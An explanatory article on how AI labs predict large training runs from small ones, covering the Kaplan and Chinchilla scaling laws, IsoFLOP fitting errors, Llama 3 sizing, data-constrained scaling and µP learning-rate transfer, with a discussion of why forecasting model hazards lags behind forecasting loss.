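# Prediction before training at AI labs: scaling laws, hyperparameter transfer and hazards

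## Why a large training run must be planned from small ones

Prediction before training means using measurements of much smaller AI models to estimate how a large one will turn out. Companies that build large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use it to choose the next model's size, the amount of training text and the training settings. They also use it to estimate how well the finished model will predict text. Forecasts of the harm a model might do are far less developed. One explanation is that developers could forecast hazards but forecast only what is profitable for them. Another is that nobody yet knows how to forecast hazards well. Pressure on developers would help much more if the first explanation is right.

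### The decision before the run

A training run is the weeks or months of computation in which a model acquires its abilities, and the developer has to make most of the important decisions before it starts. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) names two key decisions, model size and the amount of data. The developer also has to choose the settings of the training procedure. A developer who discovers halfway through that the model should have been half the size generally has to start again.

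A lab may be able to afford a second attempt at a large training run, but not the many attempts it would need to find the best size and settings by trial and error. Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and only about $500 million of it on the final runs behind its released models. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two Chinese developers whose stock-market filings disclosed their research spending. Repeating OpenAI's final runs once would have cost about another $500 million, but repeating them twenty times, with a different choice of size and settings each time, would have cost $10 billion, twice its whole research budget for computing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023)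 states that the main reason for making GPT-4's training predictable was that extensive tuning at full size was not feasible.

Labs that predict the results of large runs still experiment a great deal, but prediction lets them use runs small enough to do many. In the same figures, much of the remaining 90% went to trial runs at various scales, basic research and generating training data.

Epoch AI found in a 2024 study of 45 leading models that the cost of a final training run was rising 2.4-fold a year. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, of which at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use, according to an estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI also calculates that a run longer than about nine months no longer makes economic sense, because better chips and algorithms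 arrive in the meantime, and that the longest runs will reach this limit around 2027. A lab that has to repeat a run of several months also falls months behind its competitors.

### Loss, compute and the learning rate

A language model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The biggest models have hundreds of billions of them. Text enters the formula as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next.

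Loss measures how bad those probabilities are, so lower is better. At each position in a text, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 2.30 if it was one tenth. The model's loss is the average of these values over a large body of held-out text, meaning text that the developer kept out of training.

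Training lowers the loss in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates which way to change each parameter to reduce the loss on a batch of text, then moves all the parameters slightly that way. The learning rate sets the size of these moves. If it is too high, the steps overshoot and training can collapse, while a rate that is too low means the run ends before the model has learned all it could. The learning rate is a hyperparameter, a setting that the developer chooses before training and that training does not adjust. Other hyperparameters include the batch size and the scale of the random starting weights.

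Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the whole run. For a dense model, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, it is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs*, a blog post, explains the factor of six: per parameter and token, two operations go into making the prediction and four into working out the corrections. A model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. The formula also exposes a trade-off. On a fixed budget, doubling the parameters halves the tokens, and a huge model that has trained on too little text performs poorly. The split that gives the lowest loss for the budget is the compute-optimal one.

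### A power law with a floor

Loss falls with compute in a strikingly regular way. The curve is close to a power law, which, as Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, points out, appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor. A pure power law would eventually take the loss to zero, and that cannot happen with text, since no reader can be certain of every next word. The usual formula therefore adds a floor:

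L(C) = aC^b + c.

Here c is the floor, a sets the height of the curve above it, and b is a negative exponent that sets how fast the curve falls. A scaling law is a formula of this kind fitted to small runs.

An invented example shows how the forecast works. Suppose a developer trains three small proxy models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.64. It wants to predict the loss of the target model, the large one it intends to train with 10,000 units. The first tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, four fifths as much. If each further drop is four fifths of the last, the next two will be about 0.13 and 0.10, and the target model should reach a loss of about 2.41. With still more compute, the loss would approach a floor of 2.00.

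If the developer forgets the floor and draws a straight line on the logarithmic plot through the first and last measurements, the forecast loss is 2.32. This is less than 4% too low, but reaching 2.32 on the true curve would take more than eleven times the planned compute. Measurement error can distort the forecast similarly. If the third proxy model had a measured loss of 2.65 instead of 2.64, the forecast for the target would have moved to 2.45 and the apparent floor to 2.20.

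Researchers at MIT and IBM fitted more than a thousand scaling laws to 485 existing models. MIT News' *How to build AI scaling laws for efficient LLM training* reports their conclusions that an error of about 4% is the best one can expect, because runs that differ only in their random seed already give different results, and that a forecast with an error of up to 20% is still useful for decisions. These percentages make a forecast look somewhat better than it is, because they are measured against the whole loss, including the floor, which no choice by the developer can change. In the example, an error of under 4% in the loss is an error of a fifth in the part above the floor.

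The small runs must also be well tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they tried only 4 combinations of hyperparameters at each size, no scaling law was visible. With 64 they could see one imprecisely, and they needed 256 to estimate it accurately. Small models were more sensitive to hyperparameters than large ones. About 8% of randomly chosen combinations came close to the best achievable loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Poorly tuned proxy models therefore give misleading predictions about the target model even if the underlying law is sound. The largest model in these tests is still far smaller than a commercial one, and Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss compounds small errors.

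### Derived rules and fitted regularities

Deep learning has advanced mostly by trial and error. Even Simon, Kunin and colleagues, who advocate theory, write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that theory plays little role in day-to-day practice. Trial and error works for models that train in an afternoon, but at the largest scale a lab cannot try the alternatives and has to rely on what it has learned elsewhere.

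One way to plan a large run from small ones is to use a rule derived from theory. The main example is maximal update parametrization (µP), a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates as the network gets wider. Its inventors worked out mathematically what happens to training as the width grows without limit, and which scaling lets the network keep learning useful internal features. Labs can use the result to adjust the learning rate for a model that nobody has trained yet.

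By contrast, the form and exponent of a scaling law come from measurements. According to Simon and colleagues, no theory can yet robustly predict the exponent from the data and the design of the network. Scaling laws may later be derived from theory, as Kepler's laws were. Astronomers used those laws to predict the positions of planets for decades before Newton derived them from gravitation. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore, who trace the power law to the way models store many overlapping concepts in too little space. Their account predicts that error is inversely proportional to width, an exponent of 1, and they measured 0.91 in publicly available models. Simon and colleagues consider this one of several candidate explanations.

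Engineers can make predictions from a rule derived from theory or from a pattern fitted to data, so something can be predictable even without a theory. The two methods fail differently, because a derivation has explicit assumptions that an engineer can check against a given model. How far a fitted pattern can be trusted depends on the range of its data, which may not show that the trend changes beyond that range. The distinction is not sharp, though, since µP is a derived rule whose theory concerns infinitely wide networks and does not fully explain why it works so well in real ones.

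The distinction matters for hazards because a forecaster without a theory has to fit a curve to measurements from small models. Every small model has a loss to measure, but it may show no measurable trace of a hazardous skill. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, notes that on some benchmarks only models trained with large compute budgets perform better than random guessing.

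### Two explanations for weak hazard prediction

Hazard prediction means estimating, before a developer trains or deploys a model, what harmful behaviour or dangerous skill it will show. As described above, labs stake very large sums on forecasts from small models when those forecasts save compute, so they evidently do not believe that a model is unknowable until someone has trained it. According to the incentive explanation, if labs still forecast hazards poorly, the reason must be what they stand to gain. A better forecast of loss saves money, while a forecast of danger mostly brings delay, extra work and awkward questions.

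Experience in other industries makes this plausible. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws lessons for AI from technological disasters such as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, describes how incentives shift an organisation's effort towards improving the product and away from assessing risk, which managers see as a source of cost and delay. Hazard prediction could decline at AI labs for the same reason. However, this account does not measure how labs divide their forecasting effort, and it leaves open whether more effort would have produced good forecasts.

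The epistemic explanation holds that it would not, or not yet, because the methods, measures and data are missing. Its supporters can point out that loss is unusually easy to predict. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), despite its title, starts from the observation that loss declines smoothly during training while a particular ability arrives abruptly. Downstream capabilities, or performance on tasks that people care about, are less regular than loss even when they are harmless. Lourie and colleagues cite their own earlier work, in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. Harm is even harder to measure. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the science of evaluating advanced systems' capabilities and tendencies as nascent, and notes that unexpected capabilities often come to light only after deployment. According to the *International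 AI Safety Report 2026*, studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are rare, expensive and subject to legal and ethical limits, so it is unclear whether current tests overstate or understate the risk. These difficulties arise even with models that already exist, and a forecast made before training would face all of them too.

Both explanations may apply, and they are hard to separate. Whether something is "expensive" depends partly on what somebody is willing to pay, and a method may be missing because no one funded the search for it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, agrees that abrupt transitions prevent extrapolation for individual capabilities, but it also reports that researchers can forecast some rare harmful behaviours statistically, so the ignorance is not complete. The most useful cases for separating the explanations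 would be those where a developer had every financial reason to predict something and failed, or had a working method for predicting a hazard and did not use it.

Four questions put the cases on a common footing.

1. What did the forecaster predict? An average over millions of tokens is a different target from a single skill, and a skill is different again from a behaviour that appears once in a million conversations.
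2. Over how large an extrapolation? For a scaling law, the natural measure is the ratio between the compute of the target model and that of the largest proxy model. A forecast across a factor of 10,000 is a greater achievement than one across a factor of 10, if both come true.
3. Could anyone check the outcome? *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* sets a demanding standard: the forecaster states in advance when an ability will appear, attaches a margin of error, counts false alarms in runs where the ability never arrives, and tests the finished method blind. It dismisses indicators that skip these steps as "weather lore, not weather forecasting". For a hazard the check can itself be dangerous or illegal.
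4. Who gained from the forecast? The developer may save compute, users may get a safer product, or an outside researcher may get a publication. If the successful forecasts are mostly the profitable ones, that fits the incentive explanation. It does not prove it, because the quantities that save a lab money, loss above all, are also among the easiest to measure.

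## Choosing model size and data: the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws

OpenAI in 2020 and DeepMind in 2022 both used small training runs to predict how best to split a compute budget between model size and training text, and they reached very different answers. For about two years, developers followed OpenAI's answer and built models several times too large for their budgets, even though they had a strong financial incentive to get the prediction right.

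### OpenAI's law of 2020

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models of between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens of web text. When neither data nor training time held a model back, its loss followed

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076,

where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the number of parameters therefore multiplied the loss by 0.95. The loss also fell as a power of the number of tokens, with an exponent of 0.095, and as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.050.

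To find the best split, they looked for the model size that gave the lowest loss at each compute budget. Reading these sizes off the training runs gave

N_opt ∝ C^0.73 and D_opt ∝ C^0.27.

They also derived the first exponent from a separate formula for loss as a function of model size and training steps, and got 0.71. The two estimates agreed, but they came from the same set of runs, so any problems with those runs affected both.

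According to these exponents, most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) summarised the advice as multiplying parameters by 5.5 and tokens by 1.8 when compute increases tenfold. Kaplan and colleagues rounded these factors to five and two, and suggested that "Big models may be more important than big data."

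Kaplan and his colleagues were open about the weaknesses of their law. They had no theory to explain it, so they found it hard to say when it could be trusted. They had not tried higher learning rates for runs that stopped early, although they recommended stopping early. They also noticed that their law for compute eventually contradicted their law for data, because it forecast a lower loss than the data law allowed for the amount of text used. They estimated that this would happen at roughly 8.6 × 10²³ operations, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. DeepMind's Gopher came close to that estimate in 2021, using 5.76 × 10²³ operations.

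### Three estimates from 400 models

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They used three methods to estimate the best way to split compute between model size and training data.

One Chinchilla method uses whole training curves. Hoffmann et al. trained each model size four times, with planned lengths that differed by up to a factor of 16. At each of 1,500 compute levels, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. They then fitted power laws to those points.

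The IsoFLOP method in "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" compares models of different sizes trained with the same compute. It uses nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. Within each budget, smaller models train on more text to keep the compute equal. Plotted against the logarithm of model size, the losses for each budget form a U-shaped curve. Loss is higher on the left because the models are too small, and higher on the right because they have seen too little text. The lowest point of a parabola fitted to each curve gives the best model size for that budget, and a power law fitted to the nine best sizes describes how the best size grows with compute.

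The parametric method fits one formula to all the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the floor, A/N^α is the penalty for having a finite number of parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on a finite amount of text. The fitted version was

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28.

To find the best split for a budget C, replace D with C/(6N) and look for the N at which the loss stops falling. At that point a slightly larger model gains exactly as much as it loses through having less text, which means that αA/N^α = βB/D^β. Solving for N and D gives

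N_opt ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D_opt ∝ C^(α/(α+β)).

When α is larger relative to β, the penalty for a small model shrinks faster as the model grows, so more of any new compute should go toward training on more text.

| Estimate | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens | Effect of 10 times more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 | 5.4× parameters, 1.9× tokens |
| Training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3.2× parameters, 3.2× tokens |
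| IsoFLOP | 0.49 | 0.51 | 3.1× parameters, 3.2× tokens |
| Parametric formula | 0.46 | 0.54 | 2.9× parameters, 3.5× tokens |

If parameters and tokens grow at the same rate, their ratio stays constant, at about 20 tokens per parameter in the training-curve estimates. For example, a 1-billion-parameter model should be trained on 20.2 billion tokens, and a 10-billion-parameter model on 205 billion.

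The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives a quick way to plan a run. Since C = 6ND and D = 20N, the compute budget is C = 120N². For Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ operations, N is the square root of 4.8 × 10²¹, or about 69 billion parameters, and D is about 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind had trained Gopher with 280 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens.

The three methods gave similar exponents but different best sizes for Gopher's compute budget. The parametric formula gave 40 billion parameters, while the training curves gave 67 billion. All three estimates were extrapolations, since the largest IsoFLOP budget was about 190 times smaller than Gopher's. By all three estimates, Gopher was far too big for its budget.

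### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues first compared the two laws at a compute budget of 10²¹ operations. For this budget, the 2020 law predicted an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, and the training-curve method predicted 2.86 billion. They trained a model close to each size, with the same ratio of depth to width, and the smaller one reached a lower loss.

The two recommendations differ by a factor of 1.6 at this scale, but the gap widens with compute. Extrapolating to Gopher's budget, which was 576 times larger, gives about 480 billion parameters with the Kaplan exponent of 0.73 and 69 billion with the Chinchilla exponent of 0.50, a factor of seven.

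They then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla did better in 51 subjects and worse in 4. On 62 tasks from BIG-bench, another collection of tests, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% and Gopher 54.4%.

The parametric formula suggests why. For Gopher, the penalty is 0.05 for finite size and 0.25 for finite text, so most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. For Chinchilla, the penalties are 0.08 and 0.16. Chinchilla's total loss is only 3% lower than Gopher's (1.94 compared with 1.99), but the part above the floor is almost a fifth lower. The formula also implies that an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have had a loss of 1.941, no better than Chinchilla's 1.937.

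DeepMind also trained Chinchilla with a newer optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) than Gopher's, and kept a more precise copy of the weights. These changes clearly helped on their own in a test with 680 million parameters, so part of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher did not come from the scaling law. The comparison at 10²¹ operations is cleaner evidence for the law, but at a much smaller scale. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only two comparable runs at full size and none at intermediate sizes.

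Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher, but its output was about as toxic when the models wrote without a prompt. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports scores from an automatic toxicity classifier for 25,000 unprompted pieces of text from each model. The average was 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla, a difference the paper describes as negligible. Even a perfect forecast of Chinchilla's loss would therefore hardly have helped a developer predict how toxic its output would be.

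### Why the 2020 law was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues mainly blamed the learning-rate schedule for the difference. Developers usually raise the learning rate at the start of a run (warmup) and then lower it gradually (decay) to help the loss settle. Kaplan and colleagues had set almost all their runs to decay over the same 130 billion tokens and had used losses measured along the way. A model measured after 10 billion tokens had hardly begun its decay, so its loss was higher than if its schedule had ended there. Their results therefore understated what a model could learn from a modest amount of text.

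OpenAI's researchers had tested different schedules and concluded that the choice was "mostly irrelevant". However, they compared the schedules on a model with 3 million parameters, and their evidence mostly concerned models trained close to the point where they stop improving, whereas the researchers used their law to recommend stopping well before that.

Hoffmann and colleagues also cited model size as a reason for the different results. Many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million parameters, while most of DeepMind's had more than 500 million, and the trend bends slightly as models grow.

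The schedule explanation was plausible, but nobody had shown that a better decay would change the law. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested it in over 900 training runs with models of 5 to 901 million parameters. They began by copying the main 2020 settings and obtained an exponent of 0.84 on one dataset and 0.86 on another. That is close to the 0.88 in the original data before OpenAI's correction for batch size, the amount of text in each training step, brought it down to 0.73. They then changed the settings one at a time. On the first dataset, the results were:

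| Setting changed | Exponent for parameters | Best tokens per parameter, across budgets |
|---|---|---|
| None (2020 settings) | 0.84 | 8 to 1,536 |
| Count the last layer's compute | 0.71 | 9 to 232 |
| Shorten the warmup for small models | 0.60 | 7 to 50 |
| Match the decay to each run's length | 0.57 | 10 to 39 |
| Tune the optimiser for each size, with no decay | 0.50 | 14 to 16 |

The last layer of a language model converts its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. OpenAI left this layer out when it counted parameters and compute. The layer accounts for about 10% of the compute used by the larger models in the study but about 90% of that used by the smallest. Omitting it made the small models look far smaller than they were, which exaggerated how quickly the best model size grows with compute.

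The warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.6 billion tokens, for every model. The smallest models should have finished training before then, so completing the warmup meant processing more text than was useful. This made small models seem to need a great deal of data and larger ones comparatively little extra.

The batch size caused a similar problem. Each step used about 524,000 tokens, so a small model on a small budget took only a few hundred steps. Porian and colleagues chose the batch size, the learning rate and one other optimiser setting separately for each model size. This brought the exponent to 0.50 without any learning-rate decay, so although DeepMind's law was right, the cause it had emphasised for its rival's error was a minor one.

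All these flaws affected small models most. Correcting the warmup and optimiser settings lowered the loss substantially at small scales but only slightly at larger ones. Because the original settings harmed small models more, they changed the slope of the fitted line, and the error grew the further the line was extrapolated. Equal harm to every model would have shifted the line but left its slope roughly the same. Lourie and colleagues' finding that small models are more sensitive to hyperparameters suggests that this kind of distortion is a general danger.

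Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, also traced much of the discrepancy to the way OpenAI counted parameters, which they call the primary cause. They simulated DeepMind's study at small scale without counting the embedding parameters, which connect tokens to the model's internal calculations, and got exponents close to OpenAI's from 2020. In Porian and colleagues' sequence of corrections, counting the last layer is the largest, but it closes only about two fifths of the gap. The two studies agree that DeepMind's exponents are sound.

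OpenAI could have found the right exponent without training bigger models. Porian and colleagues recovered DeepMind's exponent with models smaller than the largest OpenAI trained for its 2020 study, and compute budgets at least 20,000 times smaller than Chinchilla's. But they knew which answer they were looking for. In 2020 nobody knew that the warmup or the last layer mattered, and a smooth curve gave researchers no reason to suspect it.

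### What the error cost

By early 2022 most of the largest language models had trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size. Porian and colleagues write that the 2020 Kaplan law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Nobody appears to have added up the extra compute these models used, but DeepMind's parametric formula allows a rough estimate for each one. The formula predicts a model's loss from its size and data, and it also gives the smallest compute budget that could have reached the same loss with a better split between the two.

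| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Share of its compute needed with the best split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA (Google) | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | about 30% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | about 35% |
| Gopher (DeepMind) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | about 25% |
| MT-NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | about 15% |
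| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | about 85% |

These shares are rough because the formula comes from DeepMind's data and the other developers used different text. The parametric method also favours smaller models than the other two methods, which is why even Chinchilla falls short of 100%. The waste is still large, and it was worst for the biggest model. Not all of it was due to the 2020 law, since developers also copied GPT-3's training setup and would have needed to collect far more text to depart from it.

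Oversized models also take more computation to run. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so Gopher needed four times as much computation per token as Chinchilla.

Checking the 2020 law would have taken relatively little compute. The two runs at 10²¹ operations that favoured DeepMind's law together used about 0.35% as much as training Gopher. But someone first had to doubt the 2020 law enough to work out an alternative and fund the comparison, even though the law had fitted its own data over many orders of magnitude. Developers had large sums at stake and loss was easy to measure, yet they relied on a bad forecast for two years, so a strong incentive to predict well is evidently not enough, even for loss. The incentive did make it worthwhile for DeepMind to use a second Gopher-sized compute budget to test its alternative.

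### Llama 3 and the price of a fitting bias

Meta ran its own IsoFLOP experiments to choose the size of its largest Llama 3 model, rather than adopting the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that these experiments used Meta's own data, with models of 40 million to 16 billion parameters and compute budgets of 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations. The best number of tokens grew as roughly C^0.53, where C is the compute budget. Extrapolating this trend 3,800-fold, to the planned budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens. Meta trained a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. It also used the small runs to forecast benchmark scores.

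That is about 39 tokens per parameter, twice the Chinchilla ratio. At the Chinchilla ratio, the same compute would have trained a model of about 563 billion parameters on 11.3 trillion tokens. Meta's researchers also saw that the IsoFLOP curves flattened around their minimums as the compute budget grew, so a modest error in model size would make little difference to the final model's performance.

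In *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (March 2026), Czech, Xu and colleagues tried to estimate the cost of such an error. "Approach 2" is the IsoFLOP method, which they found in use at Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon, among others. The method fits a symmetric parabola to the loss curve, but the real curve is usually steeper on one side, because the penalties for too few parameters and too little text shrink at different rates. The lowest point of the fitted parabola therefore sits slightly to one side of the true minimum.

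To show this, they generated noise-free points from DeepMind's published formula and applied the IsoFLOP method to them. The method recovered the correct exponent, but its predicted number of tokens was off by a constant factor. The error was 0.3% when the model sizes ranged from half to twice the optimum, and 4.1% when they ranged from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum.

Badly centred experiments can cause larger errors. Researchers have to guess where the minimum lies before they choose which sizes to train. If the guess gets less accurate as the budget grows, the exponent is wrong too, and the error increases the further they extrapolate. Czech and colleagues see signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

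They then read the Llama 3 data points off Meta's published chart and refitted them with the parametric method. Compared with this fit, the IsoFLOP method overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60%. They estimated the wasted compute at 6.5% of the 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, or about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. When they removed the compute budgets whose loss curves were badly centred or nearly flat, the two methods almost agreed.

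The dollar figure is probably too low, since it implies that the whole run cost about $22 million. Meta reports that each chip performed roughly 400 trillion operations a second. At that speed and the study's own price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would have cost about $53 million and the waste would have been about $3.4 million. Either way, the waste is small compared with the errors of 2021. The estimate also compares two fitted curves, because nobody has trained the alternative model. Lowering the token count by that much at the same compute would mean training a model of roughly 600 billion parameters on about 10 trillion tokens, which is close to the old Chinchilla rule.

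### Training past the optimum

Meta may not regret having the smaller model, because the compute-optimal calculation leaves out inference, the computation needed to run a finished model. Kaplan and colleagues noted in 2020 that a smaller model needs less of it. They estimated that a model with 0.6 times the optimal number of parameters can reach the same loss with 20% more training compute.

If a developer applied this to Chinchilla, training would take 20% more compute, or an extra 1.2 × 10²³ operations. The model would have 42 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, which would save 56 billion operations on every token it processes in use. The savings would offset the extra training after about 2.1 trillion tokens, one and a half times as many as in the original training run. This break-even point is only illustrative because the 20% comes from the flawed 2020 fits, but a popular chatbot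 can easily process enough text to make such a trade worthwhile.

For this reason, Meta trained its smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than is compute-optimal, and it reports that they outperform compute-optimal models that use the same amount of compute for inference. One pass through its corpus of about 15 trillion tokens gives the 8-billion-parameter model nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, over 90 times the Chinchilla ratio. According to Czech and colleagues, developers now usually train small and medium-sized commercial models past the optimum on purpose, but still often train the largest models close to it.

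The best size for a commercial model therefore depends on how much people will use it, which scaling laws do not predict. Demand for a new product is much harder to forecast than loss, and a developer that overestimates demand will have paid for training it did not need.

### When text runs short

DeepMind's law also assumes an unlimited supply of new text. By its training-curve estimates, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 21.2 trillion tokens, and one with 10 trillion needs 216 trillion. A developer without that much text can train on the same text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. The formula counts repeated tokens as new, although a model learns less from text it has already seen and may eventually memorise it.

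Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, extend the formula to cover repetition. They separate D, the number of unique examples, from T, the total number of examples the model processes, counting repeats:

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h/(1 + h), where h = a/N^α + b/T^β + c × N^γ/D^δ.

The first two terms of h correspond to DeepMind's penalties for too few parameters and too little training. The third is a penalty for overfitting, which happens when a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and becomes worse on new ones. This penalty rises with model size and falls with the amount of unique data. L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing. The fraction h/(1 + h) keeps the predicted loss between E and L₀, whereas in DeepMind's formula the predicted loss goes to infinity as the amount of data approaches zero.

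With a fixed amount of unique data, the overfitting term makes models do worse as they grow beyond a certain size, however much compute they receive. Bryant and Liu observed this in small networks that recognise handwritten digits. With 60,000 training images, the best network had about 250,000 parameters.

Bryant and Liu tested the formula on four sets of their own experiments, including image recognition, physical simulation and simple stories, and on five published sets of language-model runs. In each, they fitted the formula to part of the data and predicted either the runs with the most compute or the runs with the most unique data. It had the lowest error of the six formulas compared in 16 of 18 tests. The tests were fair in that they measured every formula's error on runs not used to fit it, but Bryant and Liu designed one of the six formulas, and their own experiments used models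 far smaller than commercial ones.

When data is free, the new formula gives the same split as DeepMind's. As data becomes more expensive, it gives a smaller dataset and more passes through it. The price to use in the formula depends on the field. Web text costs little to collect until the supply runs out, but an example for a physics model may require a long simulation, and medical images need expert labels. Bryant and Liu warn that each fit applies only to the type of model, data and training method used to produce it, so a developer who changes any of these has to run the small experiments again.

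## Setting the large model's learning rate from a small one

A developer that has chosen a model's size and amount of training text still has to choose the learning rate. Porian and colleagues tuned the optimiser separately for each model size, which was possible because their largest model had fewer than a billion parameters. For a much larger run, the developer has to carry the learning rate over from a small proxy model, and copying it unchanged can ruin the run. One way to adjust it is to use maximal update parametrization (µP). Some developers skip the theory, measure the best learning rate at several small sizes and extrapolate the trend.

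### Why the best learning rate drifts

A neural network processes its input in a series of layers, and its width is the number of values in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained small image-recognition networks with widths from 256 to 8,192, using the default settings of common deep-learning software. The best learning rate fell roughly tenfold over that range. The rate that worked best for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one, or made its training diverge. The researchers found a similar shift in Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models.

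The drift comes from how sums grow with width. Each value in a layer is a sum of n terms, where n is the width of the previous layer. At the start of training the weights are random, so positive and negative terms largely cancel and the sum grows only as √n. To offset this, engineers give the starting weights a variance of 1/n, which makes a typical weight about 1/√n and keeps the sum the same size at every width. Training then changes the weights in a coordinated way, so the changes add up instead of cancelling and their total grows as n. A scale that was right for random weights is therefore too large for the updates.

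Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a network small enough to work through by hand. It multiplies an input x by n input weights, multiplies the results by n output weights, and adds them up:

f(x) = (V₁U₁ + V₂U₂ + … + VₙUₙ) × x.

We write V·U for the sum in brackets. Under the standard settings, the input weights U start with a typical size of 1 and the output weights V with 1/√n. Each of the n products then has a random sign and a typical size of 1/√n, so V·U is around 1 at any width.

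One training step with a learning rate of 1 changes V to V + θU and U to U + θV. The number θ depends on the training example and on how wrong the output was, but it does not grow with width. With the new weights, the network multiplies x by

V·U + θ(U·U) + θ(V·V) + θ²(V·U).

The trouble comes from U·U, which is a sum of n squares that average 1. Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel, and the total is about n. If θ is 0.001, the term containing U·U is about 0.26 at width 256 and about 8.2 at width 8,192, so a step that slightly adjusts the narrow network is far too large for the wide one.

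Dividing the learning rate by n stops the output from exploding, because the change in V then contributes θ(U·U)/n, which is about θ at any width. But the change in U contributes only θ(V·V)/n, or about θ/n, so at width 8,192 the input weights would have almost no effect on what the network learns. Any single learning rate is therefore a compromise between moving some layers too fast and hardly moving others. This is why, even after Yang and colleagues tuned the learning rate of their widest standard Transformer, it did worse than a µP one of the same width.

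µP changes the starting weights and gives each layer its own learning rate. In the example, each V starts at about 1/n instead of 1/√n, the learning rate for V is 1/n, and the learning rate for U is n. After one step the network multiplies x by

V·U + (θ/n)(U·U) + θn(V·V) + θ²(V·U).

U·U is still about n, so the second term is about θ. V·V is now about 1/n, so the third term is also about θ. V·U is about 1/√n, which approaches zero as the network widens. The step therefore changes the output by about 2θ at both width 256 and width 8,192, and each layer supplies half of the change. Since a step has the same effect at every width, the best learning rate for the narrow network should be close to the best for the wide one.

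### The rules for Adam

The example uses plain gradient descent, which Yang and Hu had covered in an earlier paper. Language-model developers more often use Adam or its variant AdamW. Adam rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, so each step changes every weight by roughly the learning rate, η. If n weights feeding one sum all change by η in a coordinated way, the sum changes by about nη. To keep that change from growing with n, the learning rate for a hidden layer, one between the input and output layers, has to fall as 1/n.

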